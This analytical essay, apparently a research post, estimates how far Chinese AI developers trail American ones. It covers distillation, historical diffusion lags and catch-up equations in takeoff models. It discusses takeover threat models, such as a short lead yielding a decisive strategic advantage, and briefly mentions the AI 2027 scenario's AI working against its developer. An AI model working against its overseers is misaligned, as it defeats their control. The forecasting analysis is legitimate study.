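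An average lag also leaves out the scores that no follower has matched yet, which are the newest and perhaps the hardest. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 later matched a model from before those jumps, so its four-month lag doesn't show how long followers will take to match the April models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* gives an earlier example. DeepSeek-R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, but did not fully catch up with it.

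Two biases make the lag look too long. First, a company may keep its best model closed. This probably mattered little in spring 2026, since Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 2.5 points below the open Kimi K2.6. It will matter more if Chinese developers keep their best models to themselves, as Anthropic reports they have begun to do. Second, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adjust its setup to maximize their performance.

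The biases that shorten the measured lag seem larger than those that lengthen it. For overall ability in 2026, six to eight months is a better summary of the lag between Chinese and American releases than four months, and the lag between the developers' internal models could be longer.

### Training on a rival's answers

A developer with ordinary customer access can distil a rival's model by sending it many questions and training its own model to give similar answers.

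When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released a version of Alibaba's Qwen that it had trained on R1's outputs. In Epoch AI's data, both models have the same release date, but the lag of zero between them does not mean that Alibaba could have built R1.

The disputed cases involve closed American models. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but did not publish the evidence. DeepSeek's researchers later denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included many answers from OpenAI's models.

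In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot check the figures because only Anthropic has the records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

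Even if the numbers are right, they do not show how much the accused companies gained. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process, the total would be 32 billion, while developers now train large models on trillions. So the exchanges could not have replaced the main stage of training. They might still have been valuable in the later stages, where developers use much less data to teach a model to reason, write code or use tools.

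Distillation is a form of diffusion, so a follower that relies on it would slow down if the leader stopped releasing models. Such a follower may until then have kept up at least as closely as a company that did all its own research, so a short lag is a poor measure of a follower's independent ability.

### If the leader withheld its outputs

The one partial test of withholding came in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models but showed users only the answer and a summary of the reasoning. DeepSeek still released R1, which was not quite as good, about four months later. Hiding the full reasoning, the most useful part of the output, therefore did not prevent a fairly quick response, although DeepSeek could still see the answers.

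Cyber tasks offer weaker evidence. American developers block many requests for help with attacks, so rivals should find this ability harder to distil than most others. If distillation were essential, followers should be further behind on cyber tasks than elsewhere. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, whose cyber ability matched a model from four months earlier while its overall ability matched one from six months earlier. But this is only one model, and it may have learned much of this ability from answers to ordinary programming questions.

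A newer result points the other way. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined the model that Moonshot released in July 2026. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, and distillation may explain why. A model trained mostly on another model's ordinary answers might do well on ordinary tests and poorly on tasks that the other model refuses. But tuning to benchmarks, or having less computing power for training on such tasks, would produce the same pattern.

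Followers would probably fall further behind if they couldn't train on the leader's outputs, but they seem unlikely to need two years to catch up, as they did with GPT-3. They now have experienced staff, far more computing power than in 2020 and many published methods, and they can distil one another's open models. A company with good engineers but little data of its own would lose the most.

A leading developer would lose revenue if it withheld its model's outputs to prevent distillation (rivals training their own models on them), because customers pay for those outputs. It could sell access only to customers it trusts, but rivals have reportedly used fake accounts to get around such restrictions. It could instead keep its best model for internal research. This would end distillation from that model, but outsiders would have no score for it and so couldn't measure how far behind other developers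 were.

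## Why adoption lags and replication lags differ

Chinese AI developers trail American ones by roughly six to eight months, whereas older technologies took decades to reach most countries. Someone who trusts two centuries of history more than a few years of benchmark scores might argue as follows:

1. Major technologies have taken decades to spread from the leading country to the others.
2. AI is a major technology.
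3. Therefore, rivals will trail the leader in AI by years.

The history of when countries used a technology does not by itself show when a rival can build one. Drawing that conclusion requires assuming that both lags start from the same kind of event, that the average country resembles the best-placed rival, that using a technology is like building it, and that followers have similar reasons to hurry in both cases.

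| Lag | Starting event | End event | Who is behind | What the follower must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag | Someone invents the technology | A country first uses it | A country's earliest users | Buy it |
| Usage lag | The leading country reaches a certain level of use | The follower reaches the same level | A country's whole population | Use it more |
| Replication lag | A developer first achieves a capability | A rival's system matches it | One developer | Build it |

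### Different starting events

Adoption lags are measured from invention, while replication lags are measured from the leader's first working system. For example, chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The Soviet lag was 10 years and 8 months from the discovery, but only 4 years and 1 month from the American test. The difference is the six and a half years that the United States took to get from the discovery to its own test.

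A defender of the argument can subtract the leader's own lag, which still leaves an average lag of about 25 years for Comin and Hobijn's technologies. The mismatch in starting events therefore explains some, but not most, of the difference between the historical figures and the AI figures.

### The average country and the nearest rival

Those 25 years are an average over many countries, but a takeoff forecast usually concerns the nearest rival. Even if many followers are equally capable, the nearest one will have a much shorter lag than the average. Suppose a technology reaches each of twenty countries after an independent random delay with a mean of 20 years, drawn from the exponential distribution of the Eaton–Kortum model. The first country then gets the technology after an average of one year. Real delays are not independent, since a secret that is hard for one country to obtain is probably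 hard for the others as well, so one year is too short. But the nearest rival's lag would still be well below the average.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a table of strategic technology races, with the year in which each country first had the technology. Four of them went like this:

| Technology | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | United Kingdom, 1952 |
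| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | United Kingdom, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | China, 2003 |

The second country was never more than about four years behind the first, while the third country to send people into space did so 42 years after the first. These lags also depend on what counts as a match. The first American astronaut flew 23 days after Yuri Gagarin but did not go into orbit, and the first American orbital flight came nine months later. The Soviet fusion device of 1953 was a less powerful design than the American one, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb only in 1955.

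A list of races between two superpowers will mostly contain races that both finished. The Soviet Union also tried to land people on the Moon but gave up, so its lag there never ended. Bostrom's cases therefore show that the nearest rival can be very close, but not how often this happens.

### Building and using

Replication can be faster than adoption because a rival system needs only one capable organisation, whereas wide use requires a great many people and firms to change how they work. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, and George Westinghouse had opened a competing one by 1886. Yet Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) cites the economic historian Paul David's finding that electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's station opened. The large gains came when owners rearranged whole factories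 around production lines, and they had to learn by experiment how to staff and run them.

Within AI, a foreign competitor similarly replicated reasoning models before most users adopted them. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, about four months after OpenAI released the first reasoning model. Yet nearly a year after OpenAI's release, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 percent of its paying users chose a reasoning model on a given day, according to figures from OpenAI's chief executive that Narayanan discusses in an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly.

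Some of that delay had little to do with habits or institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that use of reasoning models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began deciding automatically whether a question needed one. A change in the product can end a lag in use without users learning anything.

Building a technology depends partly on people using it. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's view, explains that inventors need feedback from real-world use before they can make the next advance. Work on Waymo's self-driving cars, for example, began about 20 years ago. If AI developers need such feedback, slow adoption will slow research for both the leader and the follower. Slow adoption would lengthen the replication lag only if the leader had many more users to learn from, or earned much more from them.

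### Reasons to hurry

A country that gets electricity ten years late loses income in the meantime, but it also gets better and cheaper equipment, so waiting may be sensible. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that perhaps Edison "won" the race for electricity. He got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. Historical adoption lags therefore include time when nobody was trying very hard to adopt the technology.

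A government that expects a rival to dominate it with AI will not wait for prices to fall. If AI is no more threatening than electricity, followers may well wait, but a lag of several years would then matter less. So the transfer argument is least reliable when the lag matters most.

However, a leader in such a race also has more reason to obstruct its followers. The companies that sold cars and telephones abroad wanted foreigners to have them, whereas the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. So the stakes alone do not determine whether the lag will be short. A useful comparison is a technology that the follower desperately wanted and the leader tried to keep secret.

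### Bombs and power stations

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, even though the United States kept the design secret and the Soviet Union had just lost much of its industry in a war. Espionage helped the Soviet Union catch up. According to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, the mathematician John von Neumann was confident even during the war that Soviet spies had obtained many details of the bomb, and thought a Soviet bomb was only a matter of time. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American plutonium design. But spies could not supply the plutonium, so the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, which probably took much of the four years.

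Nuclear power spread far more slowly. The Soviet Union connected the first nuclear power station to a grid in 1954. The United Arab Emirates connected its first reactor, bought from a South Korean consortium, in 2020. Most countries still have none. Austria finished a nuclear power station in the 1970s, but its voters decided in 1978 not to switch it on. Austria's adoption lag is still growing for reasons unrelated to technical ability.

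A forecaster in 1945 who knew how slowly nuclear power would spread, and used that pace to predict the first Soviet bomb, would have been wrong by decades. This comparison is unfair because it sets one determined rival's bomb against every country's power stations, so it doesn't show that building a technology is generally faster than using it.

On a fairer comparison, the lag for fission depends more on whether it is measured to the nearest rival or to the average country than on whether it covers building or using the technology. Only ten countries have ever built a nuclear weapon, so the typical country's replication lag is already more than 80 years, but Britain, the nearest follower in nuclear power, connected a station to its grid in 1956, two years after the Soviet Union. A forecaster using historical data should therefore look first for the fastest followers, even if the only figures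 available are for adoption.

### When a short lead is enough

A lag of a few months could still be dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, imagined a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He argued that at several points in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, by 1860 iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete. At that speed of takeoff, 30 years of progress would take between just under four months and three years. On this view, an ordinary lead for a technology company could be enough to take over the world.

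The lead also has to last long enough for the leader to use it. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs took blueprints and expertise abroad. Kokotajlo replied that an entire economy leaks far more than one AI project, which would have to keep its secrets for only a few years at most. Critics objected that a project that hoards its discoveries gives up income, so rivals that sell theirs could soon outspend it. A few months later, Kokotajlo found a different mistake in his argument. He had not allowed for a general speed-up to shorten a lead measured in time. He still maintained that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive during such a takeoff.

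The American bomb monopoly is only a partial test of this, because the United States was four years ahead in one technology, not 30 years ahead in all of them. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replenishing its few bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Both were speculating, but the second reader seems right about the first year or two, when the United States knew how to build the bomb but had too few to be decisive.

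### The case for slow use

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will take decades to transform the economy, because a better model has little effect until people use it. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products, deciding to adopt a product, and the wider changes in organisations, laws and habits that they call diffusion. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model, a legal research tool that runs on it, and the law firms that might eventually use the tool.

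Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from decisions where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. The failure of one newer tool shows why institutions are cautious. The medical software company Epic built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using inputs that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it. The model did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

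Narayanan and Kapoor also note that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

None of this evidence compares one AI developer with another. Narayanan and Kapoor state that their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, and they exclude military AI. They do mention that companies have begun to share less of their research, which bears on replication, but they offer this only as a possible reason for slower progress. Their whole case for slow diffusion is compatible with rival laboratories being months apart and hospitals and factories being decades behind them.

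The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes even Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI use is slow to spread. It argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative ones. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such surveys often count harmless uses such as transcribing notes. In an American Medical Association survey, only 12 percent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The two figures are too far apart to show how widely doctors relied on AI for decisions, and both predate the current models.

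Critics argue more persuasively that an AI laboratory is the first user of its own models. Its staff are very good at using AI, and little regulation stops them from applying a new model to research as soon as it works. Hospitals could take 30 years to adopt AI without delaying a takeoff inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a takeoff would produce superintelligence, because they think the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system's technical design. But they acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself recursively.

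A leader may have to wait for clinical trials, new factories and regulatory approval before it can turn better AI into economic power. These delays would not lengthen the replication lag, so a rival would have more time to match the leader's models before the lead had much effect on anyone else.

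## What faster frontier progress does to a lag

How faster frontier progress changes a follower's lag depends on how the follower's own progress responds to a wider gap. Chinese developers trail American ones by six to eight months. If AI made research four times as fast during a takeoff, they might still trail by six to eight months, or they might stay behind by the same factor in capability, which would cut the lag to a quarter. The lag and the factor might also both change.

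### Levels and logarithms

Let *T* be the leader's capability and *A* the follower's, measured in units that can double, such as effective computing. The frontier grows at a rate *g*. In the Nelson–Phelps equation, the follower closes a share *c* of the gap in levels, *T* − *A*, each year, and it settles at *A*/*T* = *c*/(*c* + *g*). The leader is then ahead by a factor of 1 + *g*/*c*. Dividing the logarithm of that factor by *g* gives

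lag = ln(1 + *g*/*c*)/*g*.

Now suppose that the follower closes a share *c* of the gap in logarithms:

d ln *A*/d*t* = *c*(ln *T* − ln *A*).

The follower grows as fast as the leader when the logarithmic gap is *g*/*c*. The leader is then ahead by a factor of *e*^(*g*/*c*), and dividing the logarithmic gap by *g* gives

lag = 1/*c*.

The speed of the frontier has dropped out. This equation therefore produces the constant lag that Nelson and Phelps found unsatisfactory as an assumption.

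The table compares the two equations for *c* = 2 a year. At that rate, a follower would halve its gap in about four months if the leader stopped advancing. The frontier doubles every six months when *g* is 1.4 a year, and every month and a half when *g* is 5.6. The last row uses the logistic equation that Benhabib and Spiegel favoured and assumes the follower does no research. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured *c* for AI developers.

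| Gap that the follower closes | Lag, *g* = 1.4 | Lag, *g* = 5.6 | Leader's advantage, *g* = 1.4 | Leader's advantage, *g* = 5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 4.5 months | 2.9 months | 1.7 times | 3.8 times |
| Logarithms | 6 months | 6 months | 2 times | 16 times |
| Logistic | 10 months | Keeps growing | 3.3 times | Keeps growing |

A fourfold speed-up can thus shorten the lag, leave it unchanged or make it grow without limit, even with the same *c*. The leader's advantage grows in every row. It would stay constant in all three rows only if *c* also quadrupled, and the lag would then fall to a quarter of its original value.

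Economic history is little help in choosing between the levels and logarithmic equations, because they nearly agree when the frontier grows slowly relative to diffusion. If *c* is 4 percent and the frontier grows 2 percent a year, a country's lag is 20 years in levels and 25 in logarithms, a difference that errors in productivity data could easily hide. In the fast AI case, *g* is nearly three times *c*, and the leader's advantage differs fourfold between the two equations.

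Which equation suits AI better depends on whether new methods combine with old ones or replace them. Suppose that every method multiplies the benefit of the others and takes six months on average to reach the follower. The follower then lacks six months' worth of methods, however many that is, so its lag is six months and the log equation holds. But if new methods replace old ones, a follower that gets a recent method early no longer needs the older ones it lacks. Its lag is then shorter than the average delay, as in the Eaton–Kortum model, which has the levels form. AI has had both kinds of progress. Developers can combine several improvements to the transformer, but a developer that adopted the transformer had no further use for better LSTMs.

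Which equation a model uses can also depend on its units. In Gan's model, the follower closes a constant share δ of the gap in a capability index. This has the form of the levels equation for the index, but it is the log equation for research productivity, because each step up the index multiplies research productivity by the same factor.

Gan also lets the follower do research. If the leader advances at a steady speed ν and the follower's own research contributes *a*, the gap settles at (ν − *a*)/δ. Dividing by ν gives a lag of (1 − *a*/ν)/δ. A follower that is six months behind and gets four-fifths of its progress from diffusion would end up only 7.1 months behind if the leader quadrupled its speed, even if the follower's own research didn't speed up. The lag could never exceed 7.5 months, because diffusion already supplies most of the follower's progress.

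### Before the lag settles

These are long-run values, and a takeoff may be too short for the lag to reach them. Suppose that the log equation holds, *c* is 2 and the frontier's growth rate jumps overnight from 1.4 to 5.6 a year. The gap widens, so the follower speeds up too. But for the first few months the follower is still passing through levels that the leader passed through at the old, slower rate, so its lag falls.

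| Time since the speed-up | Lag | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 2 times |
| 3.5 months | 3.5 months | 5 times |
| 12 months | 5.4 months | 12 times |

The lag shrinks during the first three and a half months, even though the leader's advantage more than doubles. A lag that shrinks soon after the frontier speeds up is therefore not evidence for the levels equation or for faster diffusion.

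### What could change the diffusion rate

So far *c* has been constant, but AI good enough to speed up research would probably also change how fast ideas spread. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) uses the levels equation for a country that imports its AI and allows the share closed each year to vary over time. That paper concerns the use of AI, but the same change is easy to make for developers. It is harder to know whether *c* would rise or fall.

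AI could raise *c* by reading papers and reproducing methods for the follower. How much this helps depends on what else takes time. Suppose the average six-month delay consists of two months to hear about a method, two to write the code, and two to test it and train a model with it. AI that made coding ten times as fast would cut the delay to 4.2 months and raise *c* from 2 to about 2.9. In the fast case of the log equation, the leader's advantage would fall from 16-fold to 7-fold, still well above the original twofold. Even instant coding would raise *c* only to 3, but *c* would have to reach 8 to match a fourfold speed-up at the frontier. In Gan's model, AI makes the follower's own research ten times as productive for the same computing between the start and end of the takeoff, but it does not change the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

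Secrecy would lower *c*. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how weaker AI systems catch up with the frontier, assumes that everyone benefits from better algorithms and data. It acknowledges that leading companies may keep some of their innovations to themselves, which could slow catching up substantially. It adds that its framework still applies in the long run unless shared progress stops completely. That long-run result is of little use for forecasting a takeoff, which might be over by then.

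A leader would also have more reason for secrecy as research sped up, because each month of delay would cover more progress. If secrecy doubled the average delay to a year, which is about what Mansfield found for the workings of industrial products, *c* would fall to 1. In the fast case, the levels equation would then give a lag of 4 months and a 6.6-fold advantage, while the log equation would give 12 months and a 270-fold advantage. The equations therefore disagree most when the leader is fast and secretive, which is the situation that worries people about takeoff.

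If AI systems made most of the discoveries, a leader might leak a smaller share of them even without trying to keep them secret. Papers and job changes spread knowledge that people have. An engineer who leaves for a rival can explain the methods they worked on, but they may not have worked on more methods just because AI agents at the old employer now find ten times as many. If departing staff can carry only a fixed number of methods a month, the share of discoveries that reaches the follower falls as the total rises. Some discoveries may also be useless elsewhere. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that an innovation can be specific to one company's combination of models, hardware and the software that lets its models act as agents.

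There are two objections to this. A few methods may account for most of the gains, in which case one well-informed engineer could still pass on most of what matters. And a spy who copied the leader's code would get all the discoveries in it at once, however many there were and whoever made them. Both objections are plausible, but there is no direct evidence yet because people still direct the research at the leading companies.

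Finally, a follower needs chips to test what it learns, and AI's ability to read and write cannot make up for a shortage of them. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so quadrupling it takes a year, which is most of an eighteen-month takeoff. In Gan's scenario, the follower's catch-up time falls from twelve months to 4.4 if it has as much computing power as the leader. But a shortage would also slow the leader, probably more than it would slow a follower that can skip the leader's failed experiments. A general shortage could therefore narrow the gap by slowing the frontier more than diffusion, while a shortage that affected only the follower would widen it.

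On balance, *c* seems likely to rise less than *g* in a fast takeoff. AI can most easily shorten the coding part of the follower's delay, while secrecy and machine-made discoveries tend to lengthen the delay. If *c* does rise less than *g*, the leader's advantage would grow, though the lag in months could still rise or fall.

### Lags since the frontier sped up

Frontier progress has already sped up once. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. The table below, calculated from Epoch AI's scores, shows how long it took a Chinese model to match or beat each record-setting model.

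| Record-setting models | Frontier speed | Models matched | Average lag | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | About 6 points a year | 5 | 8.1 months | 4.2 to 18.2 months |
| September 2024 to February 2026 | 14 points a year | 10 | 6.5 months | 3.8 to 9.4 months |

The apparent drop in the lag depends entirely on GPT-4, which Chinese models took 18 months to match on these scores. Without it, the earlier average is 5.6 months, and the lag grew slightly. Chinese developers were also just starting to build large language models in 2023, so any later speedup in catching up may have come from experience and investment. The recent average is probably too low, because it leaves out three record-setting models that no Chinese model had matched by September 2026.

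The gap in points does not settle the matter either. If points on the index work like logarithms and *c* stayed constant, the log equation implies that the gap should have more than doubled. But the best Chinese model was about 5 points behind on 1 September in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and about 9 points behind on 1 January of those years. A stable gap with a faster frontier would fit equally well with a diffusion rate that rose along with the frontier's speed or with Chinese developers doing more research of their own.

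*How far behind are open models* did find a change. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 comparisons, the lag of open models was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. It is now 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The low point came four months after the frontier sped up, roughly when the log equation would predict it, but this may be a coincidence because the low point depends heavily on R1. The size of the lag on private benchmarks is also uncertain, because testers who keep their questions private often run open models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can make those models look worse than they are.

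A lag in months is a weak test of which equation is right. If *c* is 2 and the frontier speeds up from 1.4 by as much as Epoch AI's index did, the levels equation implies that the lag falls by only about a fifth. That would be hard to detect, because the lags of individual models differ by more than a factor of two. The leader's advantage should differ much more between the equations, rising from 1.7 to 2.6 times in the levels equation and from 2 to 5 times in the logarithmic one.

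CAISI's evaluations allow a rough measurement of this kind. On its scale, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out a day later. This means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high. Odds on benchmark tasks are not the same as effective compute, so this figure cannot go directly into the equations. But if CAISI repeated the comparison on the same tasks during the next speed-up, for at least a year to get past the initial dip in the lag, the results could show whether the lag or the leader's advantage was more stable.

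## How AI takeoff models represent followers

Three of the best-known takeoff models describe a single frontier with no followers, so they contain none of the catch-up equations compared above. Scenario writers usually assume that the leader is a certain number of months ahead. Gan's preprint replaces that assumption with an equation, but assumed leads still determine the equation's parameters.

### Models with one frontier

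Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model is the oldest of the three. It divides AI research into many tasks and lets AI take over more of them as effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows. Automated research then raises effective compute further. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted human-level AI in about 2040. Computing and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, so the date is mainly of historical interest.

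*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, adds a fuller account of the economy. A single planner divides output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital to maximize a representative household's consumption over time. In an optional setting with spillovers, the planner undervalues research because some of its benefits go to others, and so invests too little in it. Even in this setting, ideas reach others without delay. Epoch AI left rival firms and markets for ideas to later work.

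The AI Futures Project's own model, released in December 2025, follows the leading AI company instead of the whole economy. If *S* is the efficiency of the company's software, then

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1−β) × research effort,

where β reflects how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Research effort depends on how many experiments the company can run and how well its researchers, human or AI, choose them. The company's computing power and staff are inputs, but the equation has no term for ideas that arrive from other companies.

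Davidson's model and *GATE* use one level of algorithmic efficiency for everyone, which implies that ideas spread instantly. In the AI Futures Project's model, by contrast, no ideas spread and the leader makes every discovery itself. Any progress the leader owes to rivals' papers or former employees is counted as the result of its own research. The model therefore would not show the leader slowing down if rivals stopped publishing, though a real leader might.

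The lack of a follower matters most when forecasters use such a model to assess a slowdown. The AI Futures Project used its model to project how much American progress would slow if companies had to reserve most of their computing for customers and safety research. The project had to use a separate estimate of the American lead to judge whether China would overtake these companies.

Another of its proposals would let companies use AI for research only if the AI finished training at least nine months earlier. If a Chinese developer six months behind could still use its latest AI, it would have a better AI researcher than the American leader. The leader might still progress faster because it has more chips, but a takeoff model with one frontier cannot be used to tell which effect would be larger.

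### Leads that a scenario assumes

A scenario almost has to include followers, because its plot depends on what rivals do. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. It assumes that OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. China starts well behind, steals one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027, and is then only a few months behind.

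Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. They put their computing forecasts more or less directly into the scenario. The takeoff forecast mainly served to explain their reasoning, because changing the speed of the takeoff would have required a lot of rewriting, though it did affect the spacing of some milestones. Some numbers in the story therefore have more analysis behind them than others.

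China's lag also depended on plot choices. One of the authors later called it a toss-up whether China would also steal OpenBrain's later models. They chose a single theft partly because China was already so close that a second would have helped it little.

Much of the outcome depends on these assumed lags. When OpenBrain finds signs that its AI is working against it, China is a few months behind, and a committee must decide whether to slow down. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, it has only those few months to make its AI safe. Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors had tried to write a good ending with a longer slowdown, but could not make the international politics realistic.

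OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months over other American companies looks too long for its closest competitor. In late 2025, OpenAI slightly outscored Google's best model 23 days after Google released it, although the companies' internal models may have been further apart. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, did not expect any company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain's.

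### An equation for the follower

Gan lets the follower's position change with the leader's. Capability is an index that is 0 when AI fully automates coding and 1 when AI dominates top human experts. If the leader is at *F* and the follower at *B*, then

d*B*/d*t* = *a* + δ(*F* − *B*).

The follower's own research adds *a* each month, and diffusion closes a share δ of its gap with the leader. Diffusion stops if the follower takes the lead.

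This is the Nelson–Phelps equation with the index in place of productivity and, as in Benhabib and Spiegel's version, a term for the follower's own research. Gan cites neither pair and does not consider the logistic alternative, so the follower's copying speed rises without limit as it falls behind. The lack of a limit matters most near the end of a takeoff, when the leader accelerates and the gap widens quickly, because a follower short of chips or engineers might be unable to copy that fast.

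To find the catch-up time, suppose that *a* is constant and the leader halts with a gap of *G*₀. The gap then changes by

d*G*/d*t* = −*a* − δ*G*.

The solution is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ)*e*^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ.

The follower catches up when *G*(*t*) is zero, which happens when *e*^(δ*t*) equals 1 + δ*G*₀/*a*. The fraction δ*G*₀/*a* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Calling it *u* and taking logarithms gives the formula introduced earlier:

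catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*)/δ.

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, it was moving at a speed of *a* + δ*G*₀. Its calendar lag, which Gan calls the raw lead, was therefore *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀), and it follows that

catch-up time/calendar lag = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

This ratio is close to 1 when the follower does nearly all its own research and rises without limit as diffusion becomes more important, because the follower's progress slows from *a* + δ*G*₀ to *a* as it runs out of ideas to copy.

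### Where the 10.6 percent comes from

Gan reversed this reasoning, using an assumed lag and catch-up time to calculate *u* and how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. Both assumptions come from the AI Futures Project, which judged that the United States led China by about four to eight months and that China would need "approximately a year" to catch up if the United States halted. It gave no calculation for either figure, but explained that the catch-up time is longer than the lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms.

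The forecasters therefore already believed diffusion was important when they estimated the catch-up time. Gan's calculation shows how important diffusion would have to be for their two estimates to be consistent, but it is not independent evidence that they were right.

The table shows what a catch-up time of twelve months implies across their range of lags. The last column is calculated from the formula.

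| Assumed calendar lag | Catch-up time divided by lag | Share of progress from diffusion | Implied δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 94% | 24% a month |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 80% | 13% a month |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 58% | 7% a month |

The implied diffusion rate in the top row is more than three times the rate in the bottom row. Benchmarks cannot determine which row is right, since estimates of the Chinese lag in 2026 mostly range from six to eight months. The catch-up time is also uncertain. If "approximately a year" means nine to fifteen months, the share of progress from diffusion could range from 21 to 97 percent.

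Gan's main simulation uses a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve months. The follower's own research speeds up as its computing power grows and its AI improves. The resulting δ is 10.6 percent a month, lower than the table's 13 percent because the follower's faster research closes part of the gap. Diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. If the follower's research stayed at its initial speed, catching up would take about 16 months at the same δ.

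The simulation has three unknowns: the follower's starting position, the speed of its research and δ. Gan solved for them using three conditions: the lag, the catch-up time and the requirement that the follower start at the speed the leader had six months earlier. This leaves no data to check the result. Gan also tried a takeoff lasting 36 months instead of 18, and δ rose only to 11.2 percent. But Gan kept the lag and catch-up time the same, so the small change in δ does not make either of them more credible.

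The paper has not been peer-reviewed. It describes its calibration as illustrative and says the 81 percent figure is implied by the model rather than directly measured.

### How little research the fitted follower does

Nobody has measured δ for AI developers, but one can check whether the rest of the fitted model is plausible. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research advances at 13 percent of the leader's full speed. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing used for research doubles its speed. The follower therefore does as much research as the leader could with 1.7 percent of its own computing.

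Gan also simulated followers that do more research and copy less, but still start six months behind and at the same speed. The first column below is calculated from their relative research speeds.

| Follower's research, as a share of the leader's computing | Initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 months |
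| 50% | 0% | 6.0 months |

*Why America wins*, by the AI Futures Project, considers a fivefold American advantage in computing. A follower with a fifth of the leader's computing, used equally well, would catch up in about seven and a half months. With an elevenfold advantage, the estimate Anthropic cites, it would take a little under nine months.

The twelve-month forecast could still be right if the best Chinese developer has a much smaller fraction of its American rival's computing than China has of America's, if it uses its computing less efficiently, if research responds more strongly to computing than Gan assumes, or if the lag is longer. At least one of these must be true for the forecast to hold if the rest of the model is correct.

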